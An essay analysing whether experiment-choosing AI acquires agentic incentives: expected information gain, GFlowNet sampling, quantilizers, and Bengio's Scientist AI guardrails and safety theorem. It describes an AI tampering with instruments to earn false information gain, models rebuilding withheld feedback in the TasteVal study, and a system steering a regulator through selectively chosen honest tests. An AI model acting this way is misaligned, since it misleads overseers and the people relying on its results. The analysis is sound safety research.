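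The assumption is safe when the target is a past event or a law of nature, but not when it is a future event. Suppose nobody recovers from a certain disease without treatment, and the target is how many patients will recover next month. A trial of the treatment would reduce uncertainty about this number, but withdrawing the treatment would eliminate the uncertainty, because the number would be 0. If the target were whether the treatment works, withdrawing it would not reduce uncertainty at all. Statisticians often have good reasons to predict future outcomes instead of estimating underlying facts, but for a system that can act, that choice also determines whether it can reduce uncertainty by interfering with the world. Bengio and colleagues make the same point about a system that maximizes the long-term accuracy of its predictions, which might do well by making the world more predictable.

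In 2021 Tom Everitt and colleagues described such incentives with causal diagrams, in which arrows run from a decision through its effects to the decision maker's utility. Besides value of information, they consider value of control, which a variable has if being able to set it would improve the result. A variable can have value of control even if the decision maker can't influence it. They also define an instrumental control incentive, which exists only if the decision can affect utility through the variable, with a path of arrows leading from the decision to the variable and on to utility.

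For a scientist graded on how accurately they predict whether the drug works, that fact has value of control, because a scientist who could decide it would know the answer and get a perfect grade. But choosing between Tests A and B doesn't affect whether the drug works, so there is no arrow from the decision to that fact and no incentive to control it. If the scientist is instead graded on predicting next month's recoveries, the choice of test can affect the recoveries, so there is an arrow from the decision to them and an incentive to control them.

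Even when the target is a fixed fact, the system has an incentive to influence the instrument's readings, because its reward depends on them. This is harmless if the system has an accurate model of the instrument. Suppose the system could jam Test B so that every drug tests positive. The result would then be the same whether or not the drug works, so the test's true EIG would be 0. But suppose the reward comes from a separate program that scores the results as if Test B were working normally. A forged positive would move the recorded probability from 0.5 to 1 and earn a full bit. Bengio and colleagues warn that a system designing experiments might "tamper with the sources of information gain". The problem comes from calculating the reward with a model that the system's own actions have made false, not from EIG itself.

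The third premise of the argument therefore combines acting on the world to learn about it with having a stake in how the world turns out. A system can do the first without the second. Whether it also gains from changing the world depends on its target and how its reward is calculated.

### When one model designs experiments and another runs them

A natural precaution is to separate the system that chooses experiments from the one that carries them out. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used this separation for a different reason, to measure how well AI models design experiments regardless of how well they write code. One model, the Researcher, described each experiment in words. A second model, the Coder, which was the same in every run, wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. The Researcher never saw the code, and Jaffe and Sherburn blocked commands that would have let it run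 experiments itself. One monitoring program checked the Researcher's messages to the Coder, and another checked the Coder's replies.

The eight tasks came from AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model, and each run had 40 hours on a single processor. For comparison, 24 human experts designed experiments for the same Coder. On average, the best expert on each task needed 2.3 times as much processor time as the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same result (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

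Jaffe and Sherburn also checked whether the separation held the models back. They ran an older model, Opus 4.8, both as a Researcher working through the Coder and as a single agent that did everything. Relative to the experts, it scored 0.84 in the first arrangement and 0.80 in the second. The interval for the ratio of the two scores runs from 0.69 to 1.67, so the separation could still help or hurt performance substantially. It roughly doubled model costs, from $101 to $190 per run. The comparison gives no sign that a system has to run its own experiments to choose them well.

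The models were still not very good at first working out how to interpret their results. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts used their first experiment to measure how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

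The separation limits what the Researcher can do, but it doesn't remove the Researcher's goal. Each Researcher was trying to get the highest score on its task, not to learn as much as possible, and it could follow experiments as they ran and cancel them. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn tried withholding the scores that the Researcher normally received when it submitted a solution. The two models tested this way did less well, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. In almost every run, both models built their own test sets to replace the missing scores. Kenton and colleagues look for this kind of change. When the models' actions stopped producing the feedback they needed, they found another way to get it, without running any of the experimental code themselves.

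## Sampling experiments in proportion to information gain

A program that always runs the top-ranked experiment will run an extreme one whenever an extreme one ranks first, even if it ranks first only because its score is wrong. An alternative is to draw the experiment at random and let the scores set the odds. The program then runs experiment e with probability

P(e) = EIG(e)^β / Σ EIG(e′)^β

where the sum covers all the candidates and β is a power that someone chooses. A power of 0 makes every candidate equally likely, while a large power nearly always picks the top one, as *PowerEvaluationBALD* (2021) points out. With a power of 1, the program would run Test A 48% of the time and Test B 52% of the time. A power of 5 raises Test B's share to 60%.

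### One hazardous design among a thousand

Suppose a program can choose among 1,000 designs. Of these, 999 are ordinary and have an expected information gain (EIG) of 0.1 bits each. The last has an EIG of 2 bits but would expose the staff to a toxic gas. EIG doesn't measure that harm, so a program that maximizes EIG picks the hazardous design every time. If the program instead samples designs in proportion to EIG (a power of 1), the scores add up to 999 × 0.1 + 2 = 101.9, and the probability of picking the hazardous design is 2/101.9, or about 2%, on each draw.

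| Rule | Chance of the hazardous design | Average information, in bits | Chance of at least one hazardous pick in 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick blindly (power 0) | 0.1% | 0.10 | 10% |
| Power 1 | 2% | 0.14 | 86% |
| Power 2 | 29% | 0.64 | over 99.9% |
| Power 5 | 99.97% | 2.00 | over 99.9% |
| Maximize | 100% | 2 | 100% |

In the third column, all information above 0.1 bits comes from running the hazardous design. A laboratory that knows about the gas should therefore remove that design from the list. Compared with sampling at a power of 1, this loses less than 0.04 bits per experiment and removes the risk. Sampling is more interesting as protection against hazards that nobody has noticed.

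That protection depends on how someone draws up the list. If the hazardous design comes in 100 slight variants, each worth 2 bits, a program using a power of 1 picks one of them two-thirds of the time. A maximizer would run a hazardous design however many variants were listed.

### How a GFlowNet learns to sample

The formula is easy to apply to 1,000 designs, but there can be around 10^60 possible drug molecules or protein sequences. A generative flow network (GFlowNet) is a neural network that builds an object step by step and learns to produce each possible object with probability proportional to a given reward.

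For example, a program might design an experiment by choosing a tissue and then a test. Blood has two possible tests, with rewards of 0.1 and 0.3, and liver has one, with a reward of 0.6. We can picture one unit of water entering at the start and dividing so that each design receives an amount equal to its reward. Blood gets 0.4 of the water and liver gets 0.6, and the 0.4 then splits into 0.1 and 0.3. If the program picks each branch in proportion to its flow, it will reach the three designs 10%, 30% and 60% of the time.

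With 10^60 endpoints, nobody can add up the flows, so the network learns them from examples. Jain, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Biological Sequence Design with GFlowNets*, trained theirs by building a sequence x, calculating its reward R(x) and reducing the error

loss(x) = (log [Z · P(x) / R(x)])²

Here P(x) is the product of the probabilities of the steps that led to x, and Z is the network's running estimate of the total reward. The error is zero for every sequence only if P(x) = R(x)/Z, which is proportional sampling. During training the program takes some steps at random so it doesn't get stuck in the first good region it finds.

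Jain and colleagues used the network to propose batches of sequences over simulated rounds of testing. The reward was a combination of a sequence's predicted usefulness and the uncertainty of that prediction, rather than EIG, so the results are evidence about proportional sampling more than about information gain. In the main task, the program had ten rounds of 1,000 proposals to find short proteins that kill microbes. Its best 100 scored 0.932 on average, about the same as the 0.938 for DynaPPO, a reinforcement-learning method. But they were much more varied, with an average distance between sequences of 22.3 compared with 12.1.

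This isn't due to proportional sampling alone. A plain GFlowNet, trained without the existing data or the uncertainty estimates, scored only 0.868, and its diversity was 11.3, no better than DynaPPO's.

In a second task, which involved short DNA sequences, the full method had the highest score, 0.84. In a third, it failed. The aim was to find brightly fluorescent proteins, and the method scored 0.05, while COMs, which searches close to known sequences, scored 0.83. The available data were all mutations of a single protein, and the model that supplied the rewards predicted high scores in places where the real scores were low. (These are corrected figures, since Jain and colleagues found errors in this task after publication.)

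Later work improved on both the success and the failure. *Improving Generative Flow Networks with Path Regularization* (2022) changed how GFlowNets are trained and obtained more diverse and novel proteins on the first task. *Improved Off-policy Reinforcement Learning in Biological Sequence Design* (2024) notes that earlier ways of exploring with GFlowNets assume an accurate reward model, which researchers don't have while still collecting data. It therefore keeps the search closer to known sequences. *Bottom-Up Design of Quantum Optical Experiments Using Discrete Generative Models* (2026) used GFlowNets to design physics experiments, and the Scientist AI plan would use them to propose experiments in general.

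### What a sampler maximizes

It might seem that a program that samples has stopped maximizing anything. In fact the sampling rule is itself the solution to a maximization problem. Let R(e) be the reward of experiment e, and let q be any rule that gives each experiment a probability q(e). Score the rule by

J(q) = β · Σ q(e) · log R(e) + H(q)

where H(q) is the entropy of the choice. The first term favors high rewards and the second favors randomness. Now write π(e) = R(e)^β / Z for proportional sampling, where Z is the sum of R(e)^β over all experiments. Then β · log R(e) = log π(e) + log Z, and substituting this gives

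J(q) = log Z − Σ q(e) · log[q(e)/π(e)]

The last sum is the log score a scientist would lose by reporting π when they believed q. It is never negative and is zero only when q equals π, so proportional sampling is the only rule that maximizes J.

With a power of 1, J is 1 bit for always picking the hazardous design, 6.65 for picking blindly and 6.67 for proportional sampling. Proportional sampling is close to picking blindly at this power because doubling a design's reward counts for only as much as one extra bit of randomness. With a power of 5, a doubling counts for as much as five bits, and always picking the hazardous design brings J within a thousandth of a bit of its maximum.

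The power rule depends on the logarithm in J. Sharrock (2026), in *Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Batch Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design*, instead adds an entropy term to EIG itself. The best rule then picks experiments with probability proportional to exp(EIG/λ), where λ is the weight on randomness. This rule can pick an experiment with zero EIG, which the power rule never does. Sharrock notes that the rule is optimal only for the combined criterion, and that λ can reflect either a real preference for exploring or computational convenience.

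For people who need a single design, Sharrock suggests drawing many candidates and keeping the one with the highest estimated EIG. This brings back most of the pressure that sampling removed. In the example, the best of 100 draws at a power of 1 is the hazardous design 86% of the time.

The identity shows that randomness alone doesn't remove the reward from the choice. With a power of 1, doubling a design's EIG doubles its odds against every other design. The sampler can also be described as a maximizer with noisy scores, because adding a particular kind of random noise to the logarithm of each score and taking the highest gives the same rule (Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021, *Stochastic Batch Acquisition for Deep Active Learning*). But the identity doesn't prove that a sampler has a goal in any rich sense, since any rule that gives every experiment some chance maximizes J if we set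 β to 1 and R equal to q.

In the earlier example, a program that plans ahead could gain 0.66 bits in total by spending a week renewing its access to the laboratory, or 0.40 bits by running Test B immediately. A maximizer always renews, while a program that samples between the two plans at a power of 1 renews 62% of the time. Sampling therefore makes the program less likely to renew its access but doesn't remove the advantage of renewing.

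### Quantilizers and Thompson sampling

Jessica Taylor designed a different rule to avoid extreme choices. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as how often people would take each action, ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top few percent of that distribution. *New paper* (2015), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, calls a quantilizer a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

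Suppose the base distribution gives each of the 1,000 designs the same chance. A quantilizer that uses the top 10% picks from 100 designs, one of which is hazardous, so it picks the hazard 1% of the time. In general, using the top 10% makes no action more than ten times as likely as it is under the base distribution. The expected unforeseen harm is therefore at most ten times its value under the base distribution, provided that no action's unforeseen harm is negative.

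Proportional sampling has no such limit. If an error raised the hazardous design's estimated information gain from 2 bits to 20, a sampler with a power of 1 would pick it 17% of the time, while the quantilizer would still pick it 1% of the time. A quantilizer based on scientists' habits would also reflect their caution. If they would run the hazardous design only once in 100,000 experiments, it would run the design at most once in 10,000.

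The safety of this approach then depends on the base distribution. *When to use quantilization* defends the approach by arguing that people may forget to penalize some failures when they write a reward, but can be expected to include the mistakes they often make themselves. This is less reassuring for a new kind of experiment, because people have few habits for the quantilizer to copy. MIRI also reports that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

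Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for comparing medical treatments, randomizes for another reason. The program draws one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and does whatever would be best if it were true. After a positive result from Test A, a doctor following this rule would give the drug to about 84% of patients. As the doctor learns more, the share moves toward 0 or 100%.

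The randomness in Thompson sampling therefore comes from uncertainty about what is best, and it disappears when that uncertainty does. If the program were sure that the hazardous design is worth 2 bits, Thompson sampling would pick it every time. If the program thought the design had an even chance of being worthless, it would pick the design half the time. *Improved Exploration in GFlownets via Enhanced Epistemic Neural Networks* (2025) discusses using Thompson sampling while training a GFlowNet, to direct the search toward regions where the rewards are still uncertain. That helps the network find high rewards, which is a different purpose from avoiding extremes.

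### Whether a Bayesian has any reason to randomize

Statisticians have argued for decades about the simpler question of whether chance should play any part in an experimenter's choices. The case against it is that the expected utility of a random choice is an average of the expected utilities of the options, and an average can't exceed the highest of them, so randomizing can at best match picking the best option. Randomizing also doesn't change what the data mean, because the likelihood of a result under each hypothesis doesn't depend on how the experimenter chose the experiment.

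L. J. Savage, a founder of modern Bayesian theory, thought that this conclusion "does not sound right". *Randomization in a Bayesian Perspective* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999) quotes passages in which he suggested that randomization is needed because people are imperfect and because an investigation usually concerns more than one person.

Ghosh (2005), in *Role of Randomization in Bayesian Analysis*, explains that Kadane and Seidenfeld developed this second point by distinguishing experiments to learn from experiments to prove. An experimenter who only wants to learn doesn't need to randomize, but one who has to convince others may need to, because skeptics will wonder whether the experimenter gave the new drug to the healthiest patients. Even then, Kadane and Seidenfeld don't consider randomization essential, since any procedure that leaves the experimenter no discretion would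 address that doubt.

Other papers make a stronger case for randomizing. *Arguments for Randomizing* (1983) argues that a sophisticated bettor on balls drawn from an urn would almost certainly insist on a thorough mixing first. In *Optimal Bayesian Randomization*, Berry and Kadane (1997) construct a model in which several parties see different data and make different decisions, and randomizing is strictly better than any fixed choice.

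Banerjee, Chassang and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Experimenters*, work out when an audience makes randomizing worthwhile. In their model, an experimenter assigns N people to a treatment or a control and then adopts one policy for everybody. The experimenter maximizes a weighted average of the expected result under their own beliefs (weight λ) and the expected result under the least favorable beliefs in the audience (weight 1 − λ). An experimenter who puts nearly all the weight on their own beliefs should typically choose a fixed assignment.

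For any smaller λ, randomizing is better once the experiment is large enough. Any fixed assignment leaves some groups untested under one of the treatments, and a skeptic can believe that those groups are the ones that matter. This causes a loss of more than (1 − λ)ξ, where ξ measures how much the skeptics think the experiment could miss in the untested cases. The loss from a random assignment is at most 1/√N, where N is the number of participants. If λ is 0.5 and ξ is 1/8, as in one of the paper's examples, randomizing is better with more than 256 participants. The result assumes that the skeptics' beliefs don't depend on which assignment is drawn. If an opponent could choose the least favorable beliefs after seeing the assignment, randomizing would be useless.

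Banerjee and colleagues also study experimenters who draw several assignments and keep the one in which the two groups are most alike. A moderate number of redraws does little harm, but enough of them effectively fix the assignment and remove the protection. They recommend aiming for a set quantile, such as the best-balanced 5% of assignments, rather than an absolute standard of balance that very few assignments might meet. This is much like a quantilizer, which also uses a quantile to limit how selective the choice can become.

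These results concern who gets which treatment within an experiment, but the argument about audiences can extend to the choice between experiments. The cautious laboratory knows that a good drug gains 100 but doesn't know what a dud loses. Always running Test B leaves some regulator 8.8 worse off than Test A would, and always running Test A can leave one 30 worse off than Test B would. If the laboratory runs Test B 77% of the time and Test A 23% of the time, no regulator expects to be more than 6.8 worse off. The laboratory therefore has a reason to randomize, but no reason to set the odds by EIG. Sampling in proportion to EIG would run Test A 48% of the time and could leave a regulator 14.4 worse off on average, which is worse than always running Test B.

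### Diversity, wrong scores and extreme choices

Advocates of proportional sampling say it produces a diverse set of experiments, tolerates errors in the EIG estimates and avoids extreme choices. The evidence for these claims varies a good deal.

Diversity is the best-supported reason for sampling, at least for experiments that run in batches. If a program picks the ten designs with the highest individual scores, they may be ten versions of the same design, and the rest add little after the first. Scores can also go out of date quickly. When Kirsch and colleagues had a program choose images of handwritten digits for people to label, the order of the images that had started in the top 1% tended to reverse after about 50 labels. On a dataset with four noisy copies of each image, sampling with probability proportional to a power of the score clearly beat taking the top scorers, and it did about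 as well as BatchBALD, a method that scores whole batches jointly. Sampling took 0.2 seconds to choose 100 of 10,000 images, while BatchBALD took about an hour and a half.

But BatchBALD gets diverse batches by maximizing the joint EIG of the whole batch, which counts repeated information only once. A program with unlimited computing power therefore wouldn't need to sample to get diversity. Diversity also gives no reason to sample when choosing a single experiment, because there is no batch to diversify.

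How well sampling protects against wrong scores depends on how many are wrong. If the 2-bit design got its score from a bug and is actually harmless and uninformative, a maximizer runs it every time and gains no information. A sampler with a power of 1 still gains 0.098 bits on average, almost as much as it would without the bug. Kirsch and colleagues also describe a version that uses only the ranking of the scores. In its simplest form, it would run the top design 13% of the time, however large the error in its score. But sampling offers little protection when the scores are wrong across a whole region, as they were for the fluorescent proteins. DynaPPO scored 0.05 on that task too, and the methods that succeeded stayed close to the data. If the laboratory knows roughly how large the errors are, it can also correct the scores before choosing, which directly addresses the overestimation of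 top-ranked options.

Sampling is a weak way to avoid extreme choices. It makes any single experiment less likely to be hazardous, but a laboratory runs many experiments. To keep the chance of a hazardous pick below 1% over 100 draws, a program using a power of 1 would need about 200,000 ordinary designs on its list for each hazardous one. Sampling alone might be acceptable if the worst outcome were a ruined batch of reagents. If one hazardous experiment could kill someone, the laboratory needs a person or another system to check each design before it runs.

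## How Scientist AI proposals treat experiments

In the original plan for Scientist AI, a guardrail checks every proposed experiment, and people run the ones that pass. Bengio and colleagues (2025) proposed this to show that an AI without goals of its own could help with experiments as well as theory. By 2026, Bengio was describing choosing experiments as a step into agentic AI.

### The experiment generator of 2025

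In the plan, Scientist AI has a world model and an inference machine. The world model proposes theories to explain a body of data and assigns them posterior probabilities, and the inference machine answers questions by averaging over the theories. The best experiments are those likely to reveal the most about which theory is right, as measured by expected information gain (EIG). There are too many possible experiments to list, so a GFlowNet generates them, sampling designs with higher EIG more often.

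During training, the GFlowNet needs a reward for every design it tries, and calculating each EIG from scratch would take too long. The plan therefore trains another neural network to estimate EIG from simulated experiments. Each simulation has four steps:

1. The current generator proposes an experiment.
2. The system draws a relevant theory at random, according to the posterior probabilities.
3. It draws an outcome, assuming that the theory is correct and that someone runs the experiment.
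4. It calculates log₂[p(outcome | theory) / p(outcome)], and the estimator learns to predict this number from a description of the experiment.

In 30% of simulations of Test B, the drug works and the result is positive, which gives log₂(0.6/0.3), or 1 bit. In another 20%, the drug works but the result is negative, which is misleading and gives −0.81 bits. In the other 50%, the drug is a dud and the result is negative, which gives 0.51 bits. The average, 0.396 bits, is Test B's EIG, and the estimator can learn it without anyone testing a drug.

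People then perform or simulate the experiments that the generator proposes and add the results to the data, and the cycle starts again. The generator's reward comes entirely from the simulations, so any profit the laboratory made from a proposal would not affect the generator's training.

Since the reward is information about theories, the choice of theories affects which experiments look worthwhile. The world model's prior favors theories with short descriptions. Bengio and colleagues would also give the system all existing scientific theories so that it doesn't overlook any, though they admit that this can't guarantee finding better ones. Because computing power is limited, theories that need a lot of computation tend to be at a disadvantage. For large molecules, for example, the system would come to rely on the approximations of chemistry instead of the equations of quantum physics.

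People also decide which fields of science to train the system on. The plan includes no guidance on which theories deserve more attention, so a laboratory would have to decide that itself.

### What the guardrail checks

The guardrail is a Scientist AI that estimates whether a proposed action would cause harm. Given a safety rule in ordinary language, such as "don't endanger the staff", it estimates the probability that the action would violate at least one plausible interpretation of the rule. It rejects the action if that probability is above a threshold.

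A strict threshold limits how much anyone can learn from some experiments. Suppose a drug is either harmless or toxic, a toxic drug always causes a severe reaction, and the only way to find out is to give it to a volunteer. The probability of harm is then the probability that the drug is toxic, and the EIG is the entropy of that probability. With a threshold of 1%, the guardrail would allow the experiment only if its EIG was no more than 0.08 bits. The EIG would be highest, at 1 bit, if the volunteer had a 50% chance of a severe reaction. Most people would accept this loss of information, but the reason for accepting it is a judgement about harm, which isn't part of EIG.

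The guardrail may also miss the same dangers as the generator. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, Bengio said that the same neural network would answer both ordinary questions and the guardrail's questions about harm. If none of the network's theories allows for two reagents producing a toxic gas, its estimates of both information and harm will ignore that possibility. Asking again wouldn't help, because the 2025 plan calls for identical answers to identical queries. A chemist who reviews the designs might know about the gas, so human review adds more protection than another copy of the same model would.

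The 2025 plan allows for some of the model's errors. The system would estimate how reliable its own probabilities are, and the guardrail would apply a stricter threshold when that reliability was low. This helps when the system correctly identifies an estimate as unreliable, but not when it assigns high confidence to a wrong estimate.

### Imagining a laboratory without the AI

The plan also addresses tampering, such as jamming Test B to earn a reward for false information. The designers would exclude such interference from the experiments under consideration. They would also ask about a hypothetical world in which the AI's own computations are not part of the laboratory. The AI would then be estimating how much Test B would reveal if the machine worked normally, so jamming the machine would not be a possible answer.

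This removes the reward for planning to tamper, but it doesn't protect the machine. If a proposed procedure would accidentally disturb the machine, an EIG calculated for the hypothetical laboratory would be too high for the real one.

The hypothetical must also be compatible with the data. Bengio and colleagues point out that if a premise has zero probability, any probability conditional on it is 0/0. Every answer would then satisfy the training objective equally well, so hidden influences could affect the answer. If a laboratory's records show that the AI has chosen every test for a year, for example, the premise that the AI has never influenced the laboratory would contradict them. A narrower premise would be safer, such as that a technician thought of the next test independently.

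### A scientist with no wish to experiment

In a November 2025 talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio compared the system to a theoretical scientist, who tries to understand the data but doesn't plan experiments. He added that the system's predictions could later help with planning experiments.

Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues took this idea further in *The Scientist AI: Safe by Design, by Not Desiring* (March 2026). They work with Bengio at LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build the system. They write that the system neither performs experiments nor desires any understanding beyond what it can deduce from past data. If two theories fit the data equally well, it averages over them, with "no drive to resolve uncertainty" by intervening in the world. If asked before any test, such a system would give a probability of 0.5 that the drug works and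 0.3 that Test B would be positive, but it would have no reason to suggest running the test.

This is compatible with the 2025 pipeline if we distinguish calculating EIG from pursuing it, since a system can calculate that Test B would yield 0.396 bits without any tendency to obtain them. Fornasiere and colleagues also write that there is no channel through which a user could instill such a drive, but this is true only of the system by itself. A user can ask for the probability that the drug works and the probability of a positive result under each hypothesis. Those three numbers are enough to calculate the EIG of Test B. A laboratory could write a program that repeats the calculation for every test and runs the one with the highest EIG, in which case the drive to resolve uncertainty would be in the laboratory's program.

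The restrictions that Fornasiere and colleagues suggest for public users wouldn't prevent this. Users could ask only factual questions, not questions about how agents would behave. The three questions about Test B are all factual, and none mentions an agent. Another copy of the system would filter out queries likely to cause significant harm, but these questions look harmless.

Fornasiere and colleagues say human science is rightly "situated, shaped by the questions and interests that impact human life", and they don't recommend disinterest as a model for it. They cite Donna Haraway, Helen Longino and Roger Pielke Jr., who have argued that acknowledging where an inquiry starts from makes it more objective. They call this partiality a condition of responsibility, and want a disinterested machine because they aren't sure AI can handle that responsibility yet. This supports leaving the choice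 of research questions to people. It also means that an experiment chosen with the system's help won't be disinterested just because the system is.

Their design has a similar limit. A generator proposes hypotheses and arguments, and a neutral estimator judges them. They argue that the generator doesn't have to be neutral, much as a mathematician can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. This works well for judging what the generator proposes. If it gives Test A a value of 0.5 bits, the estimator can correct the figure to 0.366. But checking the listed experiments doesn't reveal which ones the generator left out, so a biased generator could still steer the research.

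### Experiments as a step into agency

In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio separated two problems: making the best predictions from the available information, and deciding which experiments would add to it. He said that a good probabilistic predictor can be turned into an estimator of information gain, and that someone could build an agentic system on top of it to recommend experiments. The system would have a user's goal, to acquire information, and a safety goal, to avoid harming people. He acknowledged that this enters "the realm of agentic systems".

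The proposal is close to the 2025 one. Both use a predictor to estimate information gain and a guardrail to screen the designs, and both allow the system to simply tell people which experiment to do. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues presented this arrangement to illustrate why research may not need agentic AI. The later description seems more accurate for a system that recommends whatever will increase its knowledge.

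### Training without regard to consequences

The most formal version of the proposal is *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio and colleagues, July 2026). Bengio and colleagues train the predictor on a fixed dataset. Each record is either a fact, such as a measurement or a proven theorem, or a communication act, such as "this author claimed that the drug works". The predictor is trained to estimate the posterior probability of any statement, given those records. Consequence-invariance means that training never rewards or selects a predictor for what happens when people use its answers.

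LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates how a predictor could make its own predictions come true with the example of a soccer player on Brazil's team who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup, then loses the game on purpose. A predictor trained only on past records gets no reward for such behavior, but it can still forecast the effects of its own answers if someone asks.

To define consequence invariance mathematically, Bengio and colleagues consider relabeling futures that are equally likely given the past, and require training to treat a predictor and its relabeled counterpart alike. In one example, a number goes up or down by 1 at each step, and the chance of a rise equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is accurate, so a predictor could steer the number to 10 by forecasting a likely rise below 10 and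 a likely fall above it. A consequence-invariant predictor can't do this, because any pull toward 10 would have to come with an equal pull toward −10. It could still pull the number toward zero, because the relabeling leaves zero unchanged.

Scientist AI proposals leave anything active to a scaffold, ordinary code that queries the predictor and controls what is released. In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that a competitive AI has to run experiments and gather information. They reply that the scaffold or people can do this under explicit, audited rules. Tools may be used only to improve the answer to the current question. If a learned component chooses the tools, it should count as successful when it improves the fit to the training objective, not when it brings about a result in the world.

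This rule makes sense for a calculator or a simulation, but it gives no reason to run a physical experiment. The objective measures how far the predictor is from the posterior for a fixed dataset. If the correct posterior probability that the drug works is 0.5, and the predictor assigns 0.5, its score is already perfect. Running Test B would add a record and change the correct posterior, but it couldn't improve the predictor's fit to the old data. A laboratory that wants new facts therefore has to add a separate criterion, such as EIG, to the scaffold.

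### What the safety theorem bounds

The theorem in the July paper concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. The designers first specify a harmful event. A predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of that event by more than a set limit, compared with never releasing a prediction. The theorem states that

P(training has produced a dangerous predictor) ≤ C · R

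R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when the randomly initialized predictors are grouped by how closely they match the training target. C is the most by which training can multiply that share within a group. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion.

Nobody can calculate C or R in practice. The argument for a small R is that a dangerous predictor would have to coordinate many errors. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot might have to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of 100 users to let the chatbot seriously harm them all. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, one predictor in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000 errors. Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because consequence-invariant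 training provides no signal that favors dangerous predictors.

This argument is reasonable for a predictor that deceives people over many conversations, but it offers little reassurance about a single hazardous experiment. One wrong answer about a toxic gas could hurt someone, and by the same arithmetic, 1% of predictors would give it. Bengio and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power. They also measure harm by the posterior rather than by what actually happens, so a hazard that the data don't indicate doesn't make a predictor dangerous in their sense.

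Risks can also add up over a series of experiments. Suppose each of 100 experiments raises the odds of an accident by 5%, an increase the guardrail allows. If these increases compound, an initial 0.1% chance of an accident grows to about 12%. The theorem limits how likely training is to produce a predictor whose total risk is too high. Bengio and colleagues have to assume that a perfectly trained predictor's individually acceptable answers don't add up to too much risk in order to conclude that it would be safe.

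The theorem doesn't cover agentic scaffolds, which would include a program that uses the predictor to choose and run experiments. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the paper, states this exclusion and describes agentic extensions as current research. A laboratory therefore couldn't cite the theorem as proof that its automated research program was safe.

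### How today's experiments shape the next dataset

In the July framework, a predictor's answers cannot affect the records it trained on, but they can affect a later dataset. If people act on the predictor's advice, the results may enter that dataset as ordinary observations. Bengio and colleagues assume that nobody has selected the data to bring about a particular effect. They think such selection would be difficult to do on purpose and very unlikely to happen by accident, but a system that recommends experiments selects data all the time.

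This doesn't in itself bias the predictor's beliefs. If the laboratory records everything that influenced its choice of test, the predictor can apply Bayes' theorem without correcting for that choice, and the probability that the drug works will be the same on average after the test as before. The choice still affects what people do. The regulator, who gains 100 by approving a drug that works and loses 50 by approving one that doesn't, approves whenever the probability that it works is above 1/3.

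| Test that the laboratory runs | Average probability afterwards that the drug works | Chance that the regulator approves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 100% |
| Test A | 0.5 | 50% |
| Test B | 0.5 | 30% |
| Test C, which reveals only how the body clears the drug | 0.5 | 100% |

A system with the goal of getting the drug approved could recommend Test C every time, and the regulator would never learn that some of the drugs are ineffective, even though every probability it receives is honest. Training the predictor to be honest doesn't rule this out, so the protection has to come from the generator's training. The 2025 generator's reward depends only on simulated information, which gives it no incentive to favor approval.

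That protection would disappear if real results affected which generator was kept. Suppose a company tries five versions and keeps the one whose experiments led to the most approvals. The company has then selected the generator for winning approvals, even though nobody told it to seek them. Bengio and colleagues forbid selecting predictors in this way, and their rule for components that choose tools is similar. A laboratory that adds its own experiment generator would have to extend the ban to it, which might be hard for a business that judges its research by results.

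Retraining on the new results is less of a problem, because the next predictor gets credit for explaining those results but the earlier one gets none for having prompted them. Explaining results and prompting them are harder to separate if one network keeps learning throughout the research. In the interview, Bengio said that Scientist AI could use the continual-learning methods that other developers are working on. If the developers compared several such networks after a year by how well each predicted its own laboratory's results, a network whose experiments had produced mostly easy, repetitive data would have an advantage. According to the July paper, training the predictor on feedback from its own interactions would bring back the pressure that the design is meant to exclude.

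Mistakes can also persist from one dataset to the next. Suppose a predictor is nearly certain, wrongly, that a drug's effect follows a straight line. It will prefer the earlier 60-measurement design that uses only the lowest and highest doses to the one that adds a middle dose. The new data then can't correct the mistake, and the next predictor will probably make the same choice. The July paper also requires that the data eventually reveal as much about the true causes as observation can. A laboratory that never tried the middle dose would violate this requirement.

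The GFlowNet has an advantage here. If it chose between these two designs in proportion to EIG, it would pick the three-dose design 49% of the time and soon collect the data that reveal the curve. This is a better argument for sampling than the hope that sampling will avoid hazards. Running an unusual experiment once can be enough to correct a false belief, but a sampler that rarely picks hazardous experiments could still hurt someone.

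The way a laboratory records results also matters, because the July paper treats direct measurements as facts. If someone has jammed Test B, recording "the sample was positive" would add a false fact to the dataset. "The machine printed a positive result" would still be true, and the predictor could consider whether the machine was faulty. Bengio and colleagues recommend quality checks and more caution where records may be wrong, but a laboratory that lets an AI influence its instruments should probably also record measurements as what the instrument reported.

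The assumption of a neutral dataset therefore holds only in part. Following an AI's advice on experiments need not bias the predictor toward a particular conclusion, provided that the laboratory records what it did and the model is accurate. But the advice influences which questions get answered, and so what later versions of the AI will know.

### Whether the whole cycle is an agent

Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Scientist AI has no feedback loop with the outside world. They warned that feeding its outputs and new observations back into later queries would turn it into an agent. Their research cycle has a similar but slower loop, which adds experimental results to the dataset and updates the theories.

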